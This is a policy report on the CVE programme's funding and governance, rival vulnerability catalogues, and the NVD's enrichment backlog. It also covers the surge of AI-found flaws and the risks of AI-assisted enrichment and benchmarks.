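CISA at first confirmed to journalists that the contract was due to expire, according to ITPro's *MITRE CVE program handed last minute reprieve amid funding lapse concerns*. Late that night it extended the contract by 11 months, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* reported. It used an option, which let it prolong the contract on terms already agreed instead of negotiating a new one overnight. The extension moved the deadline to March 2026 and also kept the CWE list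 of weakness types running.

MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that if CISA missed the deadline, the website would stay up but MITRE would add no new CVEs after 16 April. The existing records were in little danger because many people hold copies. Going by Rijo's count for 2025, the catalogue was growing by about 130 records a day, so a month's stoppage would have left roughly 4,000 new flaws without an entry. At the 2026 rate, it would leave more than 8,000.

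Software makers would still have published their own warnings. Numbering authorities with reserved numbers could have used them in those warnings, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of numbers in case the system faltered. But the NVD copies its records from the catalogue, and the KEV list and EPSS identify flaws by CVE number. A scanner that relied on these sources would have kept finding old flaws but missed new ones without showing an error, because it reports a machine as clean when no record matches. An AI triage agent that read the same data would have missed them too.

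The stoppage would have affected AI evaluations less and more slowly, because most of the benchmarks take their vulnerabilities from Google's archives. But a benchmark built from a few weeks of NVD records, as CVE-Bench was, would have had no records to use if the stoppage had lasted that long.

CISA and MITRE gave different explanations of the near miss. In a statement quoted in IT Brew's *CISA finds funding for Mitre's CVE program* (2025), MITRE's Barsoum said on 16 April that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that the money had not been in place. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, denied that there had been any funding problem and said the near miss was "a contract administration issue" that CISA resolved before the contract lapsed.

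Some evidence supports the funding explanation, though it doesn't prove that a shortage of money caused the delay. Nextgov/FCW's sources said CISA was facing deep cuts at the time and had already ended several other contracts or let them lapse. Pete Allor, a board member, told CSO that the programme used to compete with other projects for leftover money in CISA's budget. Hartman's account is also worrying, because if the money was there all along, slow paperwork in one agency nearly stopped the numbering of new vulnerabilities worldwide.

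### The 2026 settlement

Because the extension lasted 11 months, people in the field expected the same crisis in the spring of 2026. On 21 January the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then, according to minutes later made public.

Brumfield's sources told her that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the programme appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor described this as a move from sharing leftover money to being above the line, where "it will be funded". Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the programme was fully funded. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response branch, said in August that the programme's finances were sound, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

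That is good evidence that the March 2026 deadline no longer matters, but weaker evidence about later years. Allor qualified his description with "What I understand", and another person close to the programme called the deal "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Beardsley, writing months after the settlement, still describes CISA as paying year by year. The two accounts may be compatible, since an agency can put a programme first in its budget while Congress still sets that budget annually. But if the programme is protected only by CISA's own decision, a later director could reverse it.

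It is unclear who that director will be. CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, according to Nextgov/FCW. One Democratic and one Republican senator then planned to hold up his confirmation.

Allor also wants to know how CISA measures the programme's success, and thinks the answer "can't be secret". A protected budget could make that answer harder to get, because CISA would have less reason to explain itself once it was no longer in a crisis.

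### CISA's case and the foundation's

CISA wants to remain in charge of the CVE catalogue. Andersen's *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* bases this claim on the agency's job defending the country's infrastructure and its more than a decade of sponsoring the catalogue. In its plans for the programme, CISA promises to keep the data free and calls for "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship", which is probably an argument against private control. Software makers have an interest in how the catalogue describes flaws in their products, and security companies sell products built on it, so neither group is an obviously neutral owner.

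One advantage of a government agency is that it doesn't sell software. Another is that it can pay for a public good without persuading each user to contribute. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), CISA has also promised better records, but experts reacted sceptically to its plan.

Some of the CVE board's long-serving members had spent a year planning a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the catalogue, and they announced it during the funding scare. In their statement, they said board members had long worried that relying on one government sponsor put the programme's survival and neutrality at risk. Kent Landfield, an officer of the foundation, said the programme was "too important to be vulnerable itself", according to Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home*. The same article predicted that the catalogue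 would eventually move to the foundation, which has not happened.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, shares some of the foundation's worry. In *Strengthening the CVE Program*, it supports the programme but points out that the programme's stability relies heavily on US government oversight and money. It asks for more international cooperation.

A foundation would end the catalogue's dependence on one government's budget, but it would face the free-rider problem that tax funding avoids. If running the catalogue costs anything like the 2024 contract award, the foundation would need to raise about $40 million every year from users who could read the records without paying. The most likely large donors are software makers and security companies, and CISA's objection about conflicts of interest would apply to them. Contributions from several governments would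 avoid that conflict, but those governments would have to agree on how much each would pay.

The foundation lost much of its urgency when CISA settled the funding. Brumfield reported that the foundation was rethinking its plans. Allor, one of its founders, asked why he should wrestle a horse to the ground "when I can use it bridled". His remark suggests that some founders mainly wanted a secure and better-run programme, and would accept CISA as its sponsor if they got one.

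### A law for the catalogue

A third proposal would put the programme into US law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported it in June as a response to the previous year's contract trouble. Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides introduced it as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961, so legislators often try to attach smaller measures to it.

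According to Beardsley's post, the amendment would make CISA, which now only sponsors the programme, its legal operating authority. A new board of at most 15 people would govern the programme and write its bylaws. Up to seven seats would be permanent, for the heads of CISA and NIST and for the numbering authorities at the top of the hierarchy. After considering recommendations from Congress, industry and others, CISA's director would appoint the other members, who could include foreign officials, academics and open-source developers. At least five of the first appointees would have to come from the current board. The director could remove a member only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty.

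The amendment's funding provisions would partly address the 2025 problem. Money that Congress gave the programme would stay available until CISA had spent it, whereas most federal budgets expire at the end of the year. CISA could also accept money and services from other countries. But as Beardsley describes it, the amendment covers only whatever Congress chooses to give, so it would not prevent a cut. It might not prevent a late contract renewal either, since CISA would probably still hire a contractor to run the systems.

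Beardsley likes the idea of a board that could give the operator orders, but he worries that it could become political. He also worries that an openly American programme might lead other countries to build their own, which would undo more than 25 years of work on common numbers. He admits that this second worry may be exaggerated, since other countries cooperate happily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

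*A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA officials warned in August 2026 against rules that could make the programme less able to adapt. The warning is partly self-interested, since any agency prefers to keep its discretion, but the programme does need to adapt quickly at the moment. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by early August, which one of its staff believed was a record for any numbering authority in a year. CISA's team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time.

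The programme had also recently made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary numbering authorities for flaws that their models find in certain software. Cerkovnik called this a pilot to learn from. If a law fixed the categories of numbering authority in detail, a trial like this could need an act of Congress. As Beardsley describes it, the amendment doesn't go that far, but it calls for CISA and NIST to produce a ten-year plan to modernise the CVE programme and the NVD. He points out that it barely addresses the large volume of AI-generated reports, and that ten years is a long time to wait for a solution.

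The proposal has moved slowly in Congress. On 29 June the committee that sets the terms of House debates cleared it and other amendments for consideration. The next day the House rejected the committee's terms by 198 votes to 224, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The terms would also have attached an unrelated elections bill to the defence bill, so the vote is poor evidence of members' views on the CVE catalogue.

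The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Record reported that Democrats were blocking the bill in a dispute with the president over Iran. The Senate's draft does not mention the CVE catalogue, so negotiators from the two chambers would have to agree to add the proposal to the final text. In late November it was still awaiting action.

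The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed expire with it. Democrats take control of the Senate that month. If the final defence bill leaves the proposal out, its supporters will have to start again.

### The European and decentralised catalogues

Some governments and organisations have started their own catalogues. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the EU Vulnerability Database, which gives each entry an EU number but relies on CVE identifiers to specify the flaw. ENISA is part of the CVE programme, and Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, its top official for vulnerability management, told the Black Hat conference in August that the agency did not regard the database as a duplication of effort "whatsoever".

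GCVE is more independent. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, launched it in the week of the scare and called it a "decentralized approach", as quoted in The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. Organisations that join GCVE get a prefix and issue their own numbers under it without asking a central body for each block. GCVE reserves the prefix 0 for existing CVE numbers. For example, React2Shell is CVE-2025-55182 in the main catalogue and GCVE-0-2025-55182 in GCVE, so software can convert between the two by changing the first few characters.

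If the CVE catalogue stopped, the EU database would lose its main source of new entries, though ENISA could still issue EU numbers. GCVE's members could keep numbering flaws without MITRE, but because they assign numbers independently, two members could number the same flaw without knowing it.

Europe's interest in alternatives continued after the funding crisis. One of Brumfield's sources said some Europeans "don't want to point their technical data directly at a US-funded government thing". People have reportedly begun to discuss amending the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. Allor knew of at least three countries outside the EU that had complained about the current arrangement, and he expected CISA to respond with more international engagement.

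Such an amendment would matter more than the existence of another database. A company can now ignore the EU numbers and lose little. If European law required them while US agencies still used CVE numbers, companies selling in both markets would have to keep two sets of records and match them.

At the August conferences, Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft saw no current risk of two separate systems emerging. Her colleague Lisa Olson thought regulators still preferred CVE, but that the programme had to "rise to the moment" or a competitor could replace it. Katie Noble, a board member who leads Intel's response to flaws in its products, did not think the programme could keep up with the number of reports. If she is right, a rival could grow even without a funding crisis, because people who find flaws and wait too long for a CVE number will get an identifier elsewhere.

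### What duplicates do

A single catalogue lets everyone be sure they mean the same flaw. Chris Butera, a CISA official, made this argument about the 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software, which involved four different CVEs. "We were all talking about the same thing," he said, according to The Record (2025). With several catalogues, responders would first have to match one catalogue's numbers to another's.

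If a flaw has a CVE number and also a number in a second catalogue, and neither record mentions the other, a scanner that reads both will report the flaw twice. A company with 100 servers running the vulnerable program would get 200 alerts instead of 100. If the flaw is on the KEV list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, the scanner marks only the 100 CVE alerts as urgent, because the list uses CVE numbers, and gives the other 100 an ordinary rating. If the second record also lists the affected versions slightly wrongly, its 100 alerts stay open after the company installs the fix, and somebody (or an AI agent that the company pays for by the task) has to investigate a problem that no longer exists.

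The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a scanner that reads only CVE records reports all 100 servers as safe if a flaw is listed only in the second catalogue.

Errors in datasets are harder to see. Suppose there are ten real flaws, and attackers have exploited three of them. The CVE catalogue lists eight, including all three exploited ones. A second catalogue lists six, four of which are also in the CVE catalogue. A researcher joins both catalogues to a list of exploited flaws that uses CVE numbers, to find what share of flaws attackers exploit.

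| How the researcher builds the dataset | Rows | Rows marked as exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row per real flaw (the right answer) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All the records from both catalogues | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Only records with a CVE number | 8 | 3 | 38% |

Combining all the records makes exploitation look rarer than it is, because a duplicate under another number never matches the list of exploited flaws. If an exploited flaw is in both catalogues, the dataset contains it twice with contradictory labels, and a model trained on the data learns from both. Keeping only the CVE records omits two real flaws and makes exploitation look more common.

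Duplicates can also spoil a test. Suppose the researcher splits the 14 rows at random into two halves, trains a model on one and tests it on the other. Each of the four duplicated flaws has a 7 in 13 chance of being in both halves, so on average the test will include about two flaws that the model saw in training. Removing rows that share a CVE number would not help, because the copies have different numbers.

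### Cross-references and a standby

When catalogues give the same flaw different numbers, the usual remedy is for each record to list the flaw's other numbers. GitHub's advisories already do this. The one for React2Shell has a GitHub number and also gives the CVE number, so a tool can tell that the two records describe one flaw. This works well because nearly everyone uses CVE numbers as the common reference. Five catalogues need only five sets of links if each links to CVE, but ten if every pair has to be linked directly. Each new catalogue would then need links to all the others.

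Cross-references are also one-to-one only if the catalogues count flaws the same way, and they often won't. For example, the CVE programme rejected the separate number for React2Shell in Next.js, but another catalogue might reasonably have kept it. One CVE record would then correctly link to two records in the other catalogue, and a dataset that joined the catalogues on those links would contain some rows twice.

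CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE catalogue is not a complete list of vulnerabilities, because its numbering rules exclude some. A second catalogue that covered the excluded vulnerabilities would add information without duplicating CVE entries.

In the invented example from the first section, the catalogue costs $40 million a year and saves its users $200 million. If a collapse left users without it for six months, they would lose $100 million. A fully independent second catalogue would prevent that loss but cost another $40 million a year, plus $10 million if the duplicates wasted 5 per cent of the users' savings. On this rough calculation, spending $50 million a year to avoid a $100 million loss makes sense only if the chance of a collapse in any given year is above one in two.

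Suppose a standby organisation kept a current copy of the records and could issue numbers from the same series in an emergency, for $2 million a year. It would create no duplicates as long as only one body handed out each block of numbers, and it would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of a collapse were above one in fifty. The catalogue had one near miss in its first 26 years, so the true chance is probably much closer to one in fifty than to one in two. The calculation leaves out the damage from attacks on flaws that defenders never heard about, and including it would strengthen the case for both.

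Parts of a standby for MITRE already exist. Many organisations hold copies of the records, the numbering authorities know how to write new ones, and VulnCheck has shown that a company can reserve numbers in advance. GCVE's software can handle CVE numbers as they are. The harder part is agreeing politically, before the next crisis, who would accept and publish new records if MITRE stopped, and how scanner makers and the NVD would switch to that source. CISA could arrange this without giving up its role, and the CVE Foundation or ENISA could serve as the standby without starting a rival series of numbers.

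## The National Vulnerability Database and incomplete records

A CVE record can be published on time and still be useless to a scanner, because the numbering rules don't require a severity score or a machine-readable product name. Much of the NVD's value comes from adding them. Its analysts generally kept up with new records until early 2024 and have been behind since.

### How the backlog began

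Enrichment is slow because people do most of it by hand. Scoring a flaw's severity and listing the affected products take about 80 per cent of the time, according to *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department. The product list takes longest. Analysts must identify the vulnerable versions using CPE names from NIST's dictionary, and create any names it lacks. Some vendors send their own lists, but even large companies struggle with the format, and analysts redo the work. People outside NIST must email it to request additions to the dictionary, and an analyst handles each request manually.

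CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. At first its analysts also listed affected products, but CISA stopped this in December 2024, partly because it took so long. The NVD is now the US government's only source of these lists.

The backlog began with a lapsed contract. NIST's analysts work for a contractor, which had to be a small business under the award rules. A larger company bought the contractor in January 2021, making it ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but they had no replacement ready when the contract ended in February 2024. A new contract followed in May, but the new analysts did not finish training until November. CISA also did not renew its funding for 2024, after giving the NVD nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the database's funding. According to The Record's *Amid funding cuts, backlog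 of unanalyzed vulnerabilities in gov't database is growing*, VulnCheck found that more than 90 per cent of the records submitted after 12 February 2024 had not been analysed.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The backlog was about 13,000 records in June, and the auditors calculated that NIST needed to process 6,200 a month to clear it on time while new ones kept arriving. The promise was unrealistic, because NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and even a fully trained team that did nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

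The backlog kept growing after the analysts returned, which the lapsed contract doesn't explain. Submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still fell further behind. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) describes this as the usual condition of vulnerability databases, because analysis takes staff time and the work never ends and keeps growing.

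NIST accepted all the auditors' recommendations but disputed their account. Its lawyers said that the law requires NIST to score flaws in open-source software, that CISA had duplicated NIST's programme, and that the auditors had failed to mention a surge of CVEs that came with the rise of AI. The auditors had counted at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies did the same task on the same record, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. The programme had roughly $7.6 million in 2023, so this was a small sum, and saving it would not have cleared the backlog. More seriously, the auditors found delays in NIST's work on flaws that attackers were already using. They looked at 226 flaws that CISA had put in the KEV catalogue before NIST had analysed them. For 34 per cent, NIST took longer than one weekday, the auditors' own standard, to add its data.

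### The rules of 15 April 2026

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Three groups of flaws now get priority, as Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck's Commitment to Expanding Access to Vulnerability Enrichment*, lists them:

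- flaws in the KEV catalogue
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems and web browsers

The NVD still lists everything else, but with the label "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same label to the backlog of records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to work on a particular record, and NIST will do so when it has the staff.

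NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records that already have one, though it may still step in if a score clearly doesn't fit the flaw. The auditors had recommended something similar after testing how consistent the scores are. Three of their cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two working independently on each. The two gave identical answers for only eight of the 69 flaws completed (12 per cent), and an AI model was about as inconsistent.

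The 12 per cent makes CVSS look worse than it is, because a match required the same answer to all eight of its questions. Two people who agreed on each question 77 per cent of the time would agree on all eight only 12 per cent of the time, if their disagreements were independent. The auditors' specialists also lacked the months of training that NIST says its analysts get. Even so, the test suggests that a second opinion from NIST is less useful than it appears, particularly when the first may come from a vendor with private knowledge of the flaw.

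Dropping the scores doesn't save enough time to solve the problem. Product lists and scores together take about 80 per cent of an analyst's time, and product lists alone take more than half, so scoring takes less than 30 per cent. Without scoring, output would rise by at most 43 per cent, from 42,000 records a year to about 60,000.

The change also removes an independent check on severity scores. Most numbering authorities score flaws in their own products and have a reason to score them low. NIST raised this concern with the auditors but gave them no evidence that authorities actually score flaws too low. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to use NIST's own CVSS score, according to *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), but NIST no longer scores most new flaws.

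Bos measured the effect of the new rules on records published between 15 April and 15 June 2026. His post advertises a replacement for the NVD's data, so he has an interest in showing gaps, but the counts come from public records.

| Records published 15 April to 15 June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All, except rejected ones | 13,441 | 100% |
| Not scheduled for enrichment | 5,099 | 38% |
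| Scheduled but not yet analysed | 1,583 | 12% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| With product names from NIST | 6,755 | 50% |
| With a severity score from NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

NIST enriches about 3,400 of these records a month, close to its 2025 average of 3,500, so the new rules changed which records it enriches much more than how many. The rules also seem to have sped up its work on the records it chooses. The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under two days in June. But as Bos points out, the median leaves out records that are still waiting, which makes the delay look shorter than it is. The effect is strongest for the latest month, because the median includes only those of its records that NIST analysed quickly.

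*Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* (Poleg, 2026) followed the severity scores over a longer period. The NVD has scored more than 90 per cent of the records published in early 2024, but only about an eighth of those from mid-2026. Most of the rest still have a score from whoever reported them. Zafran's *NVD Pulls Back on Enrichment* found more than 100,000 records marked "Not Scheduled" on the NVD's dashboard, far more than the recent backlog, probably because NIST was relabelling older records at the time.

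### How many flaws in 2026, and how many from AI

Forecasts of the number of CVEs in 2026 were out of date within months. In May the auditors expected the year's total to pass 60,000. FIRST had predicted 66,000, and the catalogue passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). CISA's figure for 18 September was more than 67,000, and the website CVEForecast.org then projected 96,000 for the year, according to Mascellino (2026), *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, and another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, according to Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*.

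These numbers differ mainly because they come from different dates. The catalogue grew by roughly 470 records a day between CISA's count and Rijo's count of 81,927 on 20 October, then by about 630 a day until 14 November. At the later rate, it would end the year at around 127,000. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still gave the 96,000 forecast on 19 November, after the catalogue had passed that figure.

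The gap of about 2,500 between VulnCheck and CVE.ICU needs another explanation, since the two counts are less than a day apart. Trackers may treat rejected records differently, and they may use different dates to decide which year a record belongs to. MITRE has also acknowledged that 87 per cent of its own recent records have inaccurate publication times, and it plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). These errors affect yearly totals only around New Year, but they could matter more for an AI test that picks flaws published after a model's knowledge cutoff. If a flaw became public in March but its record is dated June, a test for a model with an April cutoff would wrongly treat the flaw as new.

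Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI-assisted searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". He is well placed to judge, but the share is hard to confirm because many researchers and companies do the searching. Outsiders can trace only a small part of it to a single AI developer. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had used two of those flaws.

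Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

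VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with Anthropic's 37,966 findings, which makes the project look like a failure. VulnCheck also notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September, and that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's own dashboard and concluded that some of it holds and some rests on a misreading.

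The 37,966 are a poor base for the comparison because most of them are still only candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Nobody can fix a flaw that Anthropic has not reported, so the roughly 5,100 it had reported are a fairer base. The count of fixes was probably too low as well. By the end of the month Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is still low and leaves thousands of known flaws without a confirmed patch.

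The ledger also suggests that the NVD has more work coming. Fewer than one in eleven of the flaws Anthropic has reported have a CVE record that credits the company. Some of the others will never get a record, but many probably will once their maintainers publish a fix. These records may also arrive sooner, because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change for serious flaws takes effect in January 2027.

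By VulnCheck's count, attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, and that share has held steady while the total has grown, which is a reasonable defence of NIST's decision to leave so many records alone. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar share for flaws that AI had found. At that rate, though, the number of exploited flaws has doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 records in 2025 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, and the KEV catalogue lists them only after they have been exploited. According to *Google* (Greig, 2026), Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public descriptions and quickly build exploits from them, which would give defenders less time to wait for the NVD.

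### What a missing field does

If NIST enriches 42,000 records in 2026, as it did in 2025, and the year's total is 100,000, 58 per cent of the records will have no NVD analysis. Bos's figure for the spring was lower, at 50 per cent, because fewer records were coming in. Google counted 10,740 new flaws in August, and if NIST enriched 3,400 records a month, more than two-thirds of those flaws would have no NVD analysis. The consequences depend on which field is missing and who is using the record.

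| Missing field | Scanner | AI triage agent | Benchmark that selects flaws by this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identifier | Finds no match and reports the machine as clean | Can work out the product from the description, but only if it reads the record | Leaves the flaw out of any set chosen by product |
| Severity score | Finds the flaw but cannot rank it | Has to judge the severity itself and may exaggerate it | Leaves the flaw out of a set limited to high scores |
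| Weakness class | Works almost normally | Gets a less informed EPSS forecast | Leaves the flaw out of a set chosen by type of weakness |

A missing software identifier does the most harm, because nothing alerts the user. If a CVE record has no CPE name, a scanner that looks only for CPE names will pass a machine running version 4.2 of a program, even when the record's plain-English description covers every version before 4.3. Half of the records in Bos's sample had no product names from NIST. Some of those records may have had identifiers from the numbering authority, so the gap may be smaller for a good scanner, but a tool that relies on the NVD alone would miss the whole half.

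A missing NVD score is less serious than the NVD's figures suggest, because most records have a score from the reporter. When a record has no score at all, the effect depends on a company's own rules. If the company's policy is to fix every flaw rated 9.0 or higher within a week and its software treats a blank as zero, an unscored critical flaw goes to the bottom of the list. If the software treats a blank as 10, staff get many false emergencies and may start to ignore them.

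An AI agent can recover much of this missing information from the prose in a record, perhaps at low cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can read one record and compare it with a company's list of software for one cent, and that 10,000 organisations each check 100,000 records a year. Each would spend $1,000, which most companies could afford, but together they would spend $10 million, more than the NVD's entire funding in 2023. They would also get different answers, since the auditors found that an AI model scored flaws no more consistently than people did. The NVD could do the work once and provide a single answer that everyone could check and correct.

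Missing data also changes what benchmarks measure. CVE-Bench, for example, took high-scoring flaws from May and June 2024, when enrichment had barely restarted, so its selection depended partly on who had supplied scores by the time the team searched.

An invented example shows how this can distort the sample. Suppose 100 flaws deserve a severity score of 9.0 or more, half of them in the products of large companies and half in small open-source projects. The large companies score all 50 of theirs, but the small projects score only 30. A benchmark that selects flaws by severity score can then draw on only 80, of which 63 per cent come from large companies instead of 50 per cent. If AI models find the small projects easier to attack, they will do worse on this benchmark than they would on all 100 flaws.

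Since April 2026, NIST has given priority to enriching NVD records for software that the US government uses. A benchmark built from fully enriched records will therefore overrepresent that software, and will probably underrepresent flaws like the one that the reporter Otto found in a WordPress plugin.

### Proposed repairs

CISA responded in September 2026 with a paper called *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. It divides quality into four parts: how the programme is run, how widely the software community takes part, the technical systems, and the content of the records. For the records, CISA suggests measuring what share meet defined criteria and how often they need correction after publication. It set no targets or deadlines for any of this.

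The experts who spoke to Starks liked the aims more than the plan. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that many of the proposed measures already exist but CISA doesn't publish them. Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype said he would believe in a quality era when he saw better data. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on package URLs for commercial software, said that nothing in the paper would help with the programme's biggest problem, which is that "a huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable software identifier.

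Alrich has a strong case, because a missing product identifier is the gap that scanners cannot work around. The CVE programme could also change this through its own rules, which already specify what a record must contain. Making an identifier compulsory would move the work from a small team at NIST to the companies that know their products best. But numbering authorities are unpaid for this work, and some might publish fewer records, or publish them later, if each one took longer. The auditors found that vendors struggle with the CPE format, which suggests that a new rule would work only if companies had a format they could use. Package URLs already provide one for much open-source software. For commercial products, NIST is building a console that would let vendors add to its dictionary directly, and it has begun updating the CPE standard.

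NIST published a request for ideas about the NVD's future on 12 August 2026. It had 30 questions and closed on 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). The questions covered, among other topics, whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for users that rely on AI (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). The request describes AI as both a cause of the rising volume and a way to handle it.

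Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek replied for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system, which is a bigger job than repairing the NVD. The changes continue the long-term plan for the CVE catalogue that the three set out in *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025). The wider scope makes sense, since many of the NVD's gaps begin in records that were incomplete when they arrived. However, NIST can't carry out the reforms alone, because it doesn't run the catalogue.

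ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), another think tank's proposal, also lists coordination between the agencies among its priorities. GCVE (2026) took a more radical view of NIST's April decision, treating the shortfall as permanent and arguing that central enrichment has reached its practical limits. It favours automated analysis by many separate organisations. That would spread the work, but users would again have to decide whose answer to trust when two organisations disagree.

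Paying for more analysts gets less attention than it deserves. Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* argues that the United States is spending too little on the NVD. If $7.6 million a year buys 42,000 enriched records, each costs about $180, and 100,000 would cost around $18 million, less than half of the roughly $40 million award for running the CVE catalogue. This estimate is rough because the budget and the record count come from different years and the budget pays for more than enrichment. New analysts would need months of training, though, and Zafran reports that NIST has lost about 705 employees since January 2025 and that the president's budget for 2027 proposes deep cuts to the agency.

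### Errors that AI enrichment would bring

With so little money for staff, NIST is turning to automation. It is developing V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help with enrichment, and plans to release it on GitHub. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a talk on 17 September about an AI agent workflow for the NVD, including problems in building it and early results.

The likely gain is large. Suppose an AI tool supplied product names for the 58,000 records left over in the earlier calculation and got 95 per cent right (an invented rate). Scanners could then detect 55,100 flaws that they would otherwise miss. The other 2,900 records would have wrong names, so scanners would still miss those flaws and could also raise false alarms on machines that don't have them. That is much better than having no names, but a wrong name is harder to notice than a blank field, and people are unlikely to go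 back and correct it. NIST could reduce this danger by marking which fields a machine filled in. The NVD's software has been able to attribute data to different sources since March 2025. Its earlier inability to do so was one reason NIST was slow to use CISA's enrichment.

Some of the tool's mistakes would come from gaps in what it reads. A tool that worked only from Meta's record for React2Shell would have left out Next.js, which NVD analysts had to add, and scanners would not have warned the owners of many vulnerable websites. An agent that can search the web and read code might have found the connection, but it would have to look beyond the record for every flaw, which costs more.

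A single model would also make its errors consistently. When several analysts misjudge flaws in different ways, some of their errors cancel out in the totals. If one model wrongly rates a certain kind of flaw as hard to exploit, the error will appear in every record of that kind, and every scanner and triage agent that uses the NVD will repeat it. But this consistency could also let NIST find the error by checking a sample and then correct all the affected records together.

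A model trained on the NVD's old scores would reproduce their faults. Volerion (2026), a company that sells automated enrichment, worked from the CVSS standard instead because "you would be training on the exact data we are trying to correct". Volerion has a product to promote, but its argument is consistent with the auditors' test. If two trained people often give different answers to the same questions, a model that learns from those answers will learn some of the disagreement.

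The obvious safeguard is for an analyst to check everything the tool produces, but that limits the gain. If the catalogue reaches 127,000 records and NIST keeps its 2025 staff, analysts would have only a third as much time for each record as they do now. Checking an AI draft may well be that fast when the draft is right. It takes longer when the draft is plausible but wrong, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good drafts in a row may stop looking closely. NIST could instead have analysts check only the most important records, such as those for flaws in the KEV catalogue, and a random sample of the rest.

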